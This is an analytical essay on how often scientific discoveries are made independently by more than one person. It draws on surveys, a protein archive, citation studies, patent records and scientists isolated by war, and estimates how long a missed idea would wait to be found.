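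When some ideas are easier to find than others, the same expression gives a minimum for the number nobody finds. People mostly find the easier ideas, so a value of m taken from those is too high for the ideas still missing. For example, suppose half of 1,000 ideas attract an average of 0.2 discoverers each and the other half 1.8. The overall average is still 1, but the number of unfound ideas rises from 368 to about 492. About 231 ideas have one discoverer and 142 have two, so the formula gives a minimum of about 187, well below the actual number. Ideas that nobody looks for, like those on the unvisited tree, don't make the minimum wrong, because they only add to the number missing.

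Now suppose that 97 of a field's 100 discoveries have one discoverer and 3 have two, which is in line with the low shares of multiples in the next section. The formula gives 97²/(2 × 3), or about 1,570 unfound ideas for the 100 found ones. By this estimate, the field has missed at least 94% of what it could have discovered.

The estimate rests on just three doublets, so misjudging whether two papers contain the same idea can change it by hundreds of missing discoveries. If the 97 apparent singletons include three unrecognised pairs of identical discoveries, the true counts are 91 singletons and 6 doublets, and the minimum drops to about 690. If one of the three doublets turns out to be borrowing, the counts are 98 and 2, and the minimum rises to about 2,400.

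A more serious problem is that the formula assumes independent sampling. Catching one beetle of a species does not make the ecologist less likely to catch another. If it did, the survey would contain too many species seen only once. Applied to discoveries, the formula assumes that the first person to find an idea has no effect on whether anyone else finds it. It also assumes that the set of findable ideas, and the chance of finding each one, stay fixed during the period, but in science one discovery often makes others possible.

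Publication breaks the assumption that discoveries are independent, and this can push Chao's estimate, which is meant to be a minimum, far above the true number. Suppose 1,000 ideas would each attract two discoverers on average if everybody kept their results secret. About 135 would go unfound. If everyone instead published at once, and each publication cut the rate of further discovery of that idea to a tenth of what it was, the same 135 would go unfound, because publication changes nothing until somebody has made the discovery. But about 759 ideas would have one discoverer, 98 would have two and only 8 would have more. Chao's formula would then give a "minimum" of more than 2,900 unfound ideas, over twenty times the real number and nearly three times the total number of ideas.

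The 1,570 missing ideas in the earlier example are therefore not a lower bound in a field where researchers read one another's work. Differences in how easy ideas are to find make the formula's estimate too low, and publication makes it too high. Without knowing how strong each effect is, nobody can tell whether the estimate is too low or too high overall. Three doublets in a hundred discoveries might mean that the field has found only a small fraction of its ideas, or that it finds most of them and its members rarely work on what they know somebody else has done.

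The bound would be reliable where people search for the same things without seeing one another's results. If ten reviewers each look for faults in the same computer program and report privately, the number of faults found by exactly one reviewer and the number found by exactly two give some indication of how many all ten missed. A funder could do something similar in research by giving several groups the same broad question and having them write down their ideas before they talk to each other. The estimate would still be only a minimum, because it would cover the ideas these groups were likely to have and miss any that none of them was equipped to think of.

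## How often discoveries turn out to be multiple

Simonton's largest collection of multiples has 1,434 cases from 1350 to 1990, by Li and colleagues' count, and took a decade of searching by hand. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of discoveries made in that period, which the list doesn't give. The rate would be one in ten if there were about 14,000 discoveries of similar importance, but only one in a thousand if there were 1.4 million.

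A list also depends on what its compiler set out to find. *Re-inventing Willis* summarises the reinventions it describes in a table of mathematical models and their inventors, so a model with only one inventor could not have been included. The paper remarks that almost everything in the table seems to have at least two rediscoveries. The branching process, which describes how family lines grow or die out, has seven entries dating from the 1840s to 1947.

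A census starts with a defined population of ideas, such as every protein structure solved in a given period, and counts how many had more than one discoverer. It also needs a way to detect second discoveries that left little trace because the researchers stopped work when a rival published. No study has fully met both conditions, but a few come close enough to give a rough rate.

The studies also count in different units. Suppose that scientists run 1,000 projects, and that in 25 of them another scientist in the group publishes the same result first. The chance of losing a race is then 2.5% per project. If a different project wins each race, 50 projects, or 5%, are part of a multiple. The 1,000 projects produce 975 different discoveries, of which 25, or 2.6%, are multiples. The chance of losing a race is therefore nearly equal to the share of discoveries that are multiples, while the share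 of projects that belong to a multiple is about twice as high.

### Asking scientists who got there first

The most direct way to find unrecorded second discoveries is to ask scientists whether they have ever been anticipated, meaning that another scientist published their discovery first. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom did this in the spring of 1966, when he surveyed 1,947 American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. He reported the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). He used probability samples, so his respondents were not just the famous scientists in the historical lists. According to Clancy, 63% said they had been anticipated at least once, and 16% said more than once. Only 1.2% said that somebody had already anticipated their current project.

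The last figure, 1.2%, covers only about half of a project, because at any given moment people are on average about halfway through their current projects. If the risk is constant throughout, the risk for a whole project is about 2.4%, which Clancy rounds to 2.5%.

That estimate rests on about 23 people. If everyone in the sample answered the question, the rate for a complete project could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 3.4% from sampling error alone. Some scientists would also have abandoned a project after losing the race and named a different one as their current work, and others would not yet have seen the rival paper, both of which would make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, because respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same discovery, and some may have counted a paper that covered only part of their work. A survey taken on one day also includes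 too many long projects, because they take up more of a scientist's time than short ones, and long projects have had longer to lose a race.

The 1.2% and 63% figures can both be right because small risks add up over a career. A scientist who runs 40 projects, each with a 2.5% chance that somebody else finishes first, has a 1 − 0.975⁴⁰ chance of being beaten at least once, or about 64%.

The two answers agree only if the respondents had completed about 40 projects on average, and nobody measured that number. If the average was only 20, which is quite possible in a sample that included young scientists, a risk of 2.5% per project would give 40% rather than 64%. Reaching 63% in 20 projects would take a risk of nearly 5% per project. The career figure is therefore compatible with a risk of 2.5% per project or with about twice that.

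The same model predicts repeated losses poorly. If each scientist has 40 projects, each with a 2.5% chance of losing a race, about 37% of scientists should lose exactly one race and about 26% should lose more than one. The survey found 47% and 16%, and a gap of ten percentage points is too large to be chance in a sample of this size.

Differences between scientists widen the gap. According to the abstract of *Competition in Science*, scientists who publish a lot and are cited often are more likely to have lost a race. Suppose half of all scientists lose 2.5 races on average and the other half lose 0.42. The share who lose at least one is still 63%, but the share who lose more than one rises to 39%, because the losses are concentrated in the first group. If each scientist's losses are independent of one another, no mixture of high-risk and low-risk scientists can bring the share who lose more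 than one below 26% while keeping the share who lose at least one at 63%.

So either the losses were not independent or the respondents did not report all of them. Scientists who lose one race may move to a less crowded problem or publish faster next time. They may also remember one painful case and forget the rest. We can't distinguish these explanations using the survey, but we can calculate a minimum rate. If 47% of scientists lost one race and 16% lost at least two, the average is at least 0.79 lost races per scientist. That is at least about 2% of projects if each scientist had 40, or 4% if each had 20.

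Hagstrom's survey is especially useful for testing Merton's claim that many second discoveries disappear because the researchers give up. A mathematician who reads a rival's proof and throws away her own notes leaves nothing in the literature, but she can still report in a survey that somebody beat her. Even with these cases included, the rate per project is probably only a few per cent. The survey misses people who would have started on a problem if they had not read the solution first.

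About a third of the respondents worried that somebody would anticipate their current work, though the estimated risk was 2.5%. The worry may still be reasonable, since being anticipated can waste years of work, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens.

The rate from 1966 could be too low for later decades. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compared Hagstrom's survey with a similar one from 1998, covering experimental biology, mathematics and physics. Scientists had become more secretive, especially in experimental biology, where only 13% in 1998 felt safe discussing their ongoing research with everyone doing similar work. Secrecy was most closely related to the fear of being beaten. If scientists hide what they are doing, rivals are less likely to notice an overlap early and change course, so more duplicated projects should reach completion.

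### Protein structures in a confidential archive

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Before publishing a structure, they normally deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that typically keeps it confidential until the paper comes out. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these deposits to find teams that had solved the same structure without seeing each other's results. They covered 1999 to 2017 and, as Clancy reports, found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discovery.

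The Protein Data Bank is the closest thing to a full census of discoveries. It holds nearly every solved protein structure, so researchers can calculate what share were solved by more than one team. The deposit dates also show that a team had finished its model before the rival's paper came out, which is much better evidence of independence than historians can usually get from letters and notebooks.

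The 2.9% figure depends on what counts as the same protein. Li and colleagues, who reuse the data, say the multiples are proteins with similarity scores above 50%. Two structures can be that similar and still differ in the part that matters to a biologist, in which case both are needed. A stricter definition would lower the figure.

Teams that never deposited a model cause an error in the other direction. Growing a usable crystal can take a long time, and a team that reads a rival's paper before its own model is ready may stop, leaving no record in the archive. According to Clancy, teams that had finished before they learned about a rival mostly published anyway, and their papers received only about 20% fewer citations than the winners'. So the work missing from the record in this field is mainly work that teams abandoned before finishing.

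Solving a known problem also differs from thinking of a new one. Structural biologists can see which proteins have no known structure yet, so two teams can easily choose the same target. In a field where most of the difficulty is in noticing that a question exists, fewer people may be working on any particular idea, but it may also be harder to tell that somebody else is working on it. Nobody has an archive of unpublished questions, so applying the 2.9% to such a field requires some allowance for error.

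### Searching the literature for pairs

Most sciences have nothing like the Protein Data Bank, so researchers have looked for multiples in published papers, using shared words or citations as a sign that two papers contain the same idea.

Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for simultaneous innovations by tracking new technical terms. Evolutionary medicine applies evolutionary biology to health and disease. They collected 6,456 publications by people connected with the field and identified technical terms in each by finding words that occurred much more often than in ordinary American English. A term counted as new if it had not appeared in the collection since 1991. If several papers introduced the same new term in the same year, they counted it as a possible case of simultaneous innovation.

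Clancy reports that 3,488 new terms entered the field between 2007 and 2011 and appeared again in at least one later year. In 197 cases (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the term. Some of those papers had the same authors, and Clancy guesses that the rate of independent discovery is nearer 2% or 3%.

Painter and colleagues examined five terms that appeared in every later year of the collection: metabolites, chromatin, triglyceride, epigenome and exome. Twenty-two papers had introduced them. The team checked for shared authors and for citations between the papers, and concluded that there were 19 independent introductions. The total is below 22 because four of the six "epigenome" papers came from overlapping groups of authors, so the team counted them as one.

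These checks test whether the papers were independent, not whether they contained the same idea. Five papers introduced "metabolites" in 2007. One modelled how the pancreas releases insulin, another measured the calories in fruit flies' diets, and a third was about the proteins involved in a rare inherited disease. None of them would have made any of the others unnecessary. Painter and colleagues say clearly that they count the arrival of a concept in the field, rather than discoveries in the usual sense. Their 5.6% is therefore probably much too high an estimate of how often two people make the same discovery, even though the method also misses ideas that arrive without a new word. Clancy's correction deals only with shared authors, so his 2% to 3% still includes unrelated papers that happen to share a word.

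Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, used citations instead. When later authors keep citing the same two papers inside the same brackets, they are probably crediting both for one finding. Bikard found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. According to Clancy, the paired papers have similar texts, came out close together, and often appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal, which is one way for editors to acknowledge a joint discovery.

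PubMed had 29.3 million papers, so the 10,927 pairs amount to about one for every 2,700 papers, or 0.04%. But most of those papers could not have qualified. Each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and at least three of the papers citing both had to be available in full text so that Bikard could see where each citation appeared. Clancy argues that the method points to a rate well below 3% as long as at least one paper in a hundred met these conditions, but at exactly one in a hundred the rate would be 3.7%. At one in ten, it would be 0.4%. Nobody can calculate a useful rate from the pairs without knowing how many papers were eligible, although the pairs are a good source of examples.

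A newer method also uses citations, but not only those from papers that cite both members of a pair. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) trains a model on chains of citations, much as language models are trained to represent words based on the words around them. The model gives each paper two vectors (lists of numbers that work like coordinates). One represents the earlier work that the paper draws on, and the other the later work that draws on it. If two papers contain the same discovery, later researchers should use them in the same way, so their second vectors should lie close together.

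Kim and colleagues first tried this on discoveries they already knew to be simultaneous, and found that the papers were each other's nearest neighbours. They then searched 332,518 papers in American Physical Society journals for nearest neighbours published in the same year, and found 18,417 pairs. Many of these pairs will not be multiples, since a paper has a nearest neighbour whether or not anyone duplicated its result.

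To see how many were real, they checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations each, excluding review articles. They classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. That left 34 of the 80 as independent discoveries, in which the authors mentioned the rival work. In one pair from 2013, two groups used lasers and ultracold atoms to imitate the behaviour of electrons in a strong magnetic field. Their papers have consecutive numbers in *Physical Review Letters*, and one group wrote that it had recently become aware of the other's similar work.

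If the proportion of 34 in 80 held for all the candidates, about 4.7% of the papers would belong to an independent multiple, and about 2.4% of discoveries would be multiples. There is no good reason to trust this estimate, even though it is close to the figures from Hagstrom's survey and the protein archive. The 80 papers were among the most heavily cited in physics, and a match between two papers with few citations is much more likely to be accidental. The search also missed pairs that were published on either side of a new year, or in which one paper appeared in another publisher's journal.

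The hand check still shows why the results of any automatic search need checking. Even among famous papers, where the evidence is best, fewer than half of the candidates were independent discoveries, so an unchecked count would have been more than twice the true number.

Kim and colleagues also found a problem with the disruption index, which Li and colleagues use to find breakthroughs. The index is high when later papers cite a work without citing its references, and low when they cite both. Suppose two teams make the same discovery and one cites the other. Later papers that credit both teams then cite a paper along with one of its references, which lowers that paper's index.

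This happened with the theory of how particles get their mass, which Peter Higgs published in 1964 at about the same time as François Englert and Robert Brout. Higgs cited Englert and Brout's paper, which lowered his own paper's score from 0.28 to −0.27. Englert and Brout's paper scores 0.15. Li and colleagues considered only papers that scored above 0.2, so on these scores their search would have missed both.

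Li and colleagues' method can also count too many cases, because it groups breakthroughs that share a most-cited reference. To support this grouping, they show that highly disruptive papers share a field label with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for labels picked at random. But there are only 292 labels, and one of them is "molecular biology", so two papers can share a label and even a most-cited reference yet report quite different things. The study begins with 12,564 highly cited papers and gives no rate for ordinary ones, so it cannot replace the smaller censuses.

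### Why patent disputes give such a low figure

Patents seem well suited to counting multiples, because governments keep complete records and inventors have money at stake. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to make an invention rather than the first to apply. When two parties applied for substantially the same invention, the patent office could open a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first.

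The economists Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides this by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the years when the disputed ones were probably filed, and gets 0.02%. In one respect this overstates the rate, since it counts every decision as a true multiple, although the patent office found in 3.5% of cases that the inventions did not interfere. Even so, it is less than a hundredth of the figures from Hagstrom's survey and the protein archive.

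Most of the difference probably arises because an interference was a legal contest over particular claims, and a second inventor who could not prove an earlier date had little to gain from one. Such an inventor might withdraw the application or narrow it until it no longer overlapped with the rival's. Many others would have searched the existing patents and dropped the idea before applying. The 1,329 decisions therefore leave out most of the ways a second invention can end.

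Patent claims also describe inventions narrowly, so de Laval and Parsons could both have patented their steam turbines without any conflict.

Other records from the same patent office give far higher figures. Clancy cites a study by Christopher Cotropia and David Schwartz of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners cited about 14% of them in rejecting a later application, filed between 2008 and 2017, because it was not new. Many of those rejections were minor, since applicants often start with broad claims they expect to narrow. Using other data on how many rejected applications ultimately fail, Clancy estimates that at most 8% of the patents blocked a later application completely. The true share could be higher, because a patent cited against several applications has several chances to block one.

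Not all these later applicants are independent inventors, either. Some will have known about the earlier patent and tried to get a slightly altered version past the examiner. A rule change in 2000 provides some evidence on this. The office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing instead of waiting until it granted the patent, and Clancy reports that the number of later applications overlapping with pending ones fell by only 5% to 15%. The fall should have been much larger if most of the overlap had come from inventors who would have stopped once they could see the earlier application. The remaining overlap must have come from people who did not search, searched and missed it, or went ahead anyway.

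The patent office's records can yield a duplication rate of 0.02% or several per cent, depending on which event one counts and how long one waits for it. They are therefore not good evidence that inventors duplicate one another a hundred times less often than scientists do.

### A rate for ordinary papers

| Study | What it counts | Result | Why it may be too low | Why it may be too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
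| Hagstrom, 1966 | Current projects of US academics | About 2.5% per project | Scientists had already dropped some projects | Partial overlaps count |
| Hill and Stein, 1999–2017 | Protein structures | 2.9% of proteins | Some teams stopped before depositing a model | Similar proteins count as the same |
| Painter and colleagues, 2007–2011 | New terms in evolutionary medicine | 5.6% of terms | Some ideas arrive without a new term | Unrelated papers can share a term |
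| Bikard | Biomedical papers cited together | 10,927 pairs, or 0.04% of all papers | Most papers could not qualify | Authors may cite related but different findings together |
| Kim and colleagues | Physics papers that later work uses alike | 34 of 80 checked papers independent; no general rate | Pairs in different years or other journals are missing | The checked papers are all highly cited |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, 1998–2014 | US patent interference decisions | 0.02% of applications | Most overlaps never led to a decision | Some decisions found no interference |

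Hagstrom's survey and the protein archive deserve the most weight because each covers a defined population and can detect duplicates that did not become famous. They are also unlikely to share errors, since one relies on scientists' memories and the other on dated deposits. Both give a rate between 2% and 3%. A reasonable range for ordinary papers is wider, about 1% to 5%, because Hagstrom's figure rests on a small number of people, the length of his respondents' careers is uncertain, and the definition of a matching protein is loose.

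This is an average, and rates vary widely because ideas that look important in advance attract more competitors. A typical paper on a minor question may well have a rate below 1%. The range also covers only people working on the same thing at about the same time, so the chance that somebody would eventually have made the discovery is higher and depends on how long one waits.

Even within this range, the previous section's estimates of missing ideas vary about fivefold. For 100 discoveries, Chao's formula gives about 4,900 unfound ideas if one is a doublet and the rest are singletons, but about 900 if five are doublets. That uncertainty remains even with the best censuses available, and the effect of publication can make the formula wrong by much more.

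At least 95% of recorded discoveries are singletons, which Merton treated as the exception. He could still be right about what would have happened without publication, but then each of those singletons must have had a runner-up who never finished or never started, and whom neither a survey nor a confidential archive picked up. Hagstrom's survey should have caught many of the people who had started and then stopped. If the missing runners-up exist, most were probably people who could have taken up the problem but had not yet done so when the answer appeared.

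## How long a missed idea waits to be found

If the first team to have an idea had dropped it, somebody else might have found it within months, after decades or never. The share of discoveries that are multiples does not by itself measure this wait. Publication deters rivals, so a second discovery usually enters the record only if somebody else finishes between the first team's start and its publication, a window of perhaps a year or two. Estimating the wait therefore requires converting the share of multiples into a yearly rate.

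### From a share of multiples to a yearly rate

Call the rediscovery rate h. This is the yearly rate at which someone else would find an idea that its first finder had dropped. Call the length of the window w, in years. If h is constant, the chance that nobody else has found the idea shrinks by the same proportion every month, much as a radioactive material decays. After w years it is e^(−hw), so the share of discoveries with a second discoverer is

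share = 1 − e^(−hw)

Turning this round gives the rate:

h = −ln(1 − share) / w

The chance that nobody finds the dropped idea within T years is then

e^(−hT)

Suppose 2.5% of discoveries are multiples, meaning that someone else makes them independently within a year. Then h, the yearly chance of rediscovery, is about 2.5%. An idea that its first finder drops would have a 60% chance of going unfound for another 20 years, and the average wait would be about 40 years.

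Clancy made this calculation with shares of 2% and 3%. If a project takes one year, the chance that nobody publishes the idea in the next 20 years is between 54% and 67%. If it takes two years, the same shares imply a lower yearly rate, and the chance is between 74% and 82%. He thinks it quite plausible that most papers and patents, if erased from history, would have no independent replacement for two decades.

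He also tried a 10% yearly chance of discovery, his guess for ideas that many people can see are important. Half of those would be found within seven years, and only 12% would remain unfound after 20. The claim that losing one discoverer delays a field only slightly may therefore be roughly true of ideas that many people are pursuing, but it seems false for the ordinary paper.

These results depend on the length of the window as much as on the share:

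| Share of discoveries that are multiples | Window | Rediscovery rate | Still unfound after 20 years | Time until half are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 years | 0.5% a year | 90% | 138 years |
| 2.5% | 2 years | 1.3% a year | 78% | 55 years |
| 2.5% | 1 year | 2.5% a year | 60% | 27 years |
| 2.5% | 6 months | 5.1% a year | 36% | 14 years |
| 5% | 6 months | 10.3% a year | 13% | 7 years |

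All the shares in the table are between 1% and 5%, the range that the surveys and archives support for ordinary papers. Yet the time until half the ideas are found varies from seven years to more than a century.

The two best censuses cover different time windows. Hagstrom's covers a whole project, while the Protein Data Bank's opens only when the first team has finished its model and may be much shorter. If the Protein Data Bank's window lasted six months, its 2.9% share would imply a rate of nearly 6% a year, and 31% of dropped structures would still be unsolved after 20 years. If the window lasted a year, 56% would still be unsolved. The yearly rates in the two studies may therefore be quite different, even though the shares are similar.

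Clancy estimates that at most 8% of patents are reinvented within a decade, which he converts to about 0.8% a year. At that rate, 85% of inventions would still be unfound after 20 years. This calculation extrapolates to 20 years from ten years of data rather than one, but he hesitates to rely on it much because patent records are a poor guide to independent invention.

### Whether the rate stays constant

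If someone drops an idea today, their field will soon have better instruments and more related results, but it may also lose interest in the subject. Clancy raises both possibilities and says the rate at which others find dropped ideas could rise or fall.

When the rate changes, the chance that an idea is still unfound is e raised to minus the sum of the yearly rates. Suppose the rate starts at 2.5% a year and doubles every five years as tools improve. After 20 years, only about 7% of dropped ideas would be unfound, compared with 60% at a constant rate. If the rate halves every five years instead, 84% would be unfound after 20 years. That figure would hardly change afterwards, however long the wait, because the later rates add so little to the total. Somebody eventually finds every idea if the rate is constant, but not necessarily if it falls.

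Technology offers some evidence of rising rates. Gwern's *Timing Technology* describes ideas that people had long before anyone could make them work. People foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and displays were good enough, and many companies tried and failed to sell it in the meantime. For most of that time, the yearly chance of a usable headset was close to zero, and it rose only when the parts became cheap.

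Even then, someone had to try. Gwern quotes Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, as saying that anyone could have built his device for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008, but that nobody was paying attention. Luckey has an obvious interest in this version of events. Still, it fits Merton's condition that people must be working on the problem. (These examples concern products, and the idea itself had occurred to many people already, so they are a loose guide to how long a scientific idea waits.)

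The average rate can also fall even if no single idea becomes harder to find. Suppose that 90% of ideas have a 1% chance each year of being found by someone else and the other 10% have a 16% chance, for an average of 2.5%. After 20 years, 74% of the ideas are still unfound, compared with 60% if every idea had a 2.5% chance. Nearly all of the remaining ideas are the harder ones, so the average chance of finding one in the following year is about 1%. An idea that has already waited 20 years is therefore likely to wait longer than an average idea that someone has just dropped.

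### Scientists cut off from one another

The best way to measure the rediscovery rate would be to split a scientific community in two, stop all communication between the halves, and see how many of one half's discoveries the other half also makes. Researchers in one half would then not abandon a problem because someone in the other had published the solution. Wars and political divisions have created conditions fairly close to this.

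*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies how the First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in the Central Powers. It uses arrival stamps on journals in Harvard's library to measure how slowly news travelled. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500 days. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues, and the boycott did not formally end until 1926.

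In papers from 160 leading journals, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy side, relative to citations to work from the home country, fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers showed no such fall, so Iaria and colleagues reasonably conclude that scientists mostly did not know about the newer work, rather than that they refused to credit their enemies.

They then compared paper titles, using a method that treats words as related when they tend to occur in the same contexts. For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from its own country and the most similar one from the other side. After 1914, similarity to the other side fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity at home, as the two communities drifted towards different topics.

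Diverging titles are weaker evidence than a failure to rediscover. Scientists on both sides might have made the same important discovery but followed it up differently, so their titles would diverge even though neither side had missed anything. Papers with similar titles can also report different results. And much of the similarity before the war came from scientists reading and extending one another's work, so some of it would have disappeared when the journals stopped arriving, whatever the rediscovery rate.

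Iaria and colleagues compared the output of scientists whose fields had relied on top research from the other side in the First World War with that of scientists whose fields had relied on research from home. After 1914, the number of papers American biochemists published each year fell by about 30% relative to the number published by American biologists, who had depended less on foreign work. Fields that lost access to foreign research also produced less work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. If scientists at home had quickly made the discoveries they could no longer read about, these losses should have been small. This suggests that replacements came slowly, though the study doesn't identify any specific discovery that one side made and the other missed.

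Twelve years is also too short a time to expect many replacements. If each side had half of the world's scientists, it would find the other's ideas at about half the usual rate, or 1.25% a year. Even complete isolation from 1914 to 1926 would then have led each side to rediscover only about 14% of what the other had found.

Soviet and American mathematicians were separated for much longer, with varying strictness, from 1922 to 1992, according to Borjas and Doran (2012) in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. In a political campaign in 1936, the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin was accused of saving his best results for foreign journals. After that, Soviet mathematicians published almost exclusively at home and in Russian. The authorities opened letters from abroad.

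By the 1980s, American and Soviet mathematicians specialized in very different fields. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran attribute much of this difference to where a few influential people happened to work. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that shaped Soviet mathematics for decades. John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same in the United States for the topology of manifolds (the study of curved spaces of any dimension), and the body of work their students produced was "never replicated in the Soviet Union".

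That is still a claim about whole subjects, and it has the same weakness as the wartime titles. The case of Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, is closer to a missed idea. He had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. In 1990 he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, about it and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. In the newspaper report that Borjas and Doran quote, Diaconis says that the two men will be able to solve it together. So the Americans had missed some useful methods, but it is not clear that they had missed a solution, though the story is often told as if the Soviets already had one.

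Rediscovery can also be quick. In January 1962 NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII, launched the previous August, had found a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet papers had appeared in 1960 and 1961. The Americans repeated the discovery after only about two years, in a field where both countries were spending heavily and any suitable instrument sent to the right place would detect the belt.

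The case also reveals a problem with the Soviet evidence. Translations of many Soviet journals had been available since 1949, so Americans could have read some of the work they appeared to have missed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled, and the share going to Soviet papers from before 1990 rose 40% above its earlier trend. Old papers would hardly have gained readers if Americans had already known their contents or found equivalents, but citations alone cannot distinguish results Americans had never reached from results they had simply not read.

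The arrival of Soviet mathematicians did not greatly increase the total US output of mathematics. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have already spread between the two countries, or that mathematicians in both had found them independently. Paper counts cannot confirm this, because journal space and university jobs were limited. Borjas and Doran found that Americans who worked on the same subjects as the newcomers published less, which could happen whether or not the Soviet ideas were new.

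Clancy proposes a better test, which is to take the 100 most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West and check how many had an American counterpart. If the papers had been isolated for 20 years, a 2.5% yearly chance of rediscovery would produce about 40 counterparts, and a 10% chance would produce about 88. A sample of 100 papers is large enough to distinguish these rates. The test would measure the rate only for highly cited results, and researchers would have to decide in advance how close a counterpart must be. No published study appears to have done it.

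### Results that people found and ignored

Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but few people noticed until 1900, when three botanists published similar results. So few scientists knew of Mendel's paper that it could not have discouraged many of them from doing the same work. The 34-year gap therefore gives some idea of how long the laws would have gone undiscovered without him.

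The 34-year wait for Mendel's laws to be rediscovered is unremarkable. At a rediscovery rate of 3% a year, an idea has a 36% chance of waiting at least that long. The three rediscoveries in a single year are much harder to explain. At the same rate, after one person has rediscovered an idea, the chance that two more will do so within twelve months is less than one in 2,000. The rate must have been far higher in 1900 than in the decades before. By then cell biologists had described chromosomes and how dividing cells share them out, and more botanists were doing crossing experiments. But historians have questioned whether all three men reached the laws before reading Mendel. If only two did, the chance of such a coincidence at a constant rate is about 3%, and the case for a sudden rise is much weaker.

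Other scientists took 34 years to rediscover Mendel's laws, and during that time nearly everybody ignored his paper, which already contained them. A field needs more people looking in new places to find ideas it has missed, but noticing results that are already published requires people to read more widely. Mendel's work may have made little difference to when the laws became known. One contributor to a 2024 forum discussion, *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, points out that others later found them without him.

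People can also understand a result and have no use for it. In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, Pievani describes how Edouard Benedictus, a French chemist, dropped a flask in the early 1900s and noticed that the broken pieces stayed together because a solution had dried inside and left a film on the glass. Benedictus had discovered safety glass, but he put it in a cupboard and came back to it only when cars had created a market. Dating the invention by its first use would overestimate how long it took to find.

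Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little attention for decades and then suddenly becomes influential. A well-known example is Einstein's 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on whether quantum mechanics completely describes reality. The physicist Niels Bohr answered it the same year, so leading physicists knew about it. Late citation therefore measures how long a result took to become useful or fashionable. It can help estimate the rediscovery rate only if somebody also checks whether other people reached the same result while the paper was ignored.

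### Discoveries that nobody else was near

Lists of multiples have been growing for a century, but hardly anyone has tried to list discoveries that would not have happened for a long time without their discoverer. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who calls these discoveries "counterfactual", started a 2024 discussion to collect examples. He argued that researchers who want their own work to make a difference should study them, because someone else would soon have made the other discoveries anyway. His tentative examples were Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on germs as a cause of disease.

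Special relativity is a weak example of an idea that waited a long time to be found. Wentworth recalled that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the mathematics 20 years before Einstein, and that nobody had understood what it meant. Lorentz had published parts of it in the 1890s, but he gave the equations in their full form only in 1904, a year before Einstein's paper. Einstein later wrote that the theory had been ripe for discovery in 1905. But Lorentz went on believing in the ether (a substance that physicists thought carried light) even after he had read Einstein. Without Einstein, other physicists would probably have had the equations at about the same time, but they might have taken years longer to accept what the equations implied about space and time.

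Shannon is a stronger candidate. In 1948 he showed that any communication channel has a single capacity, measured in bits, whatever kind of message it carries. According to Wentworth, the closest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist some 20 years before, contained none of the central ideas. But the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published a closely related measure of information in the same year as Shannon. The two men knew each other's work, so this is not a clear case of independent discovery, and Wiener did not have Shannon's main theorems. Still, it suggests that at least one other person was thinking along similar lines by 1948.

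A 20-year gap is also less surprising when people have searched for one. Even if every important idea had a 10% chance of discovery each year once its ingredients were available, about 12% would wait at least 20 years by chance. Someone searching through 300 famous discoveries would then find about 36 such gaps, even though none of those ideas was unusually hard to reach.

The long delay in accepting continental drift came after the idea had been found. Alfred Wegener's theory seemed absurd to most geologists in the early twentieth century and won general acceptance only after the discovery of seafloor spreading in the 1960s. The science writer Philip Ball (2016) notes that several other people imagined something similar in the same period as Wegener. Penicillin may be a similar case. Wentworth himself says, citing a chatbot, that somebody had noticed the effect of mould on bacteria 30 years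 earlier and that nobody had followed it up as a medicine.

A short lead can still be valuable. A reply to Wentworth describes a hypothetical field whose important discoveries have to come in a fixed order, one each year. Making next year's discovery this year brings all the later ones forward by a year too, even if a rival was only a year behind. This works only if the rest of the field can speed up to match, and if the pace isn't set by something else, such as the cost of equipment.

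The main objection is that a true singleton is very hard to verify, because publication stops any rivals who might have made the same discovery. Pievani similarly says that we have "no counterproof" and warns that hindsight can make an accident look like destiny. Hindsight can also make an ordinary discovery look like the work of an irreplaceable genius.

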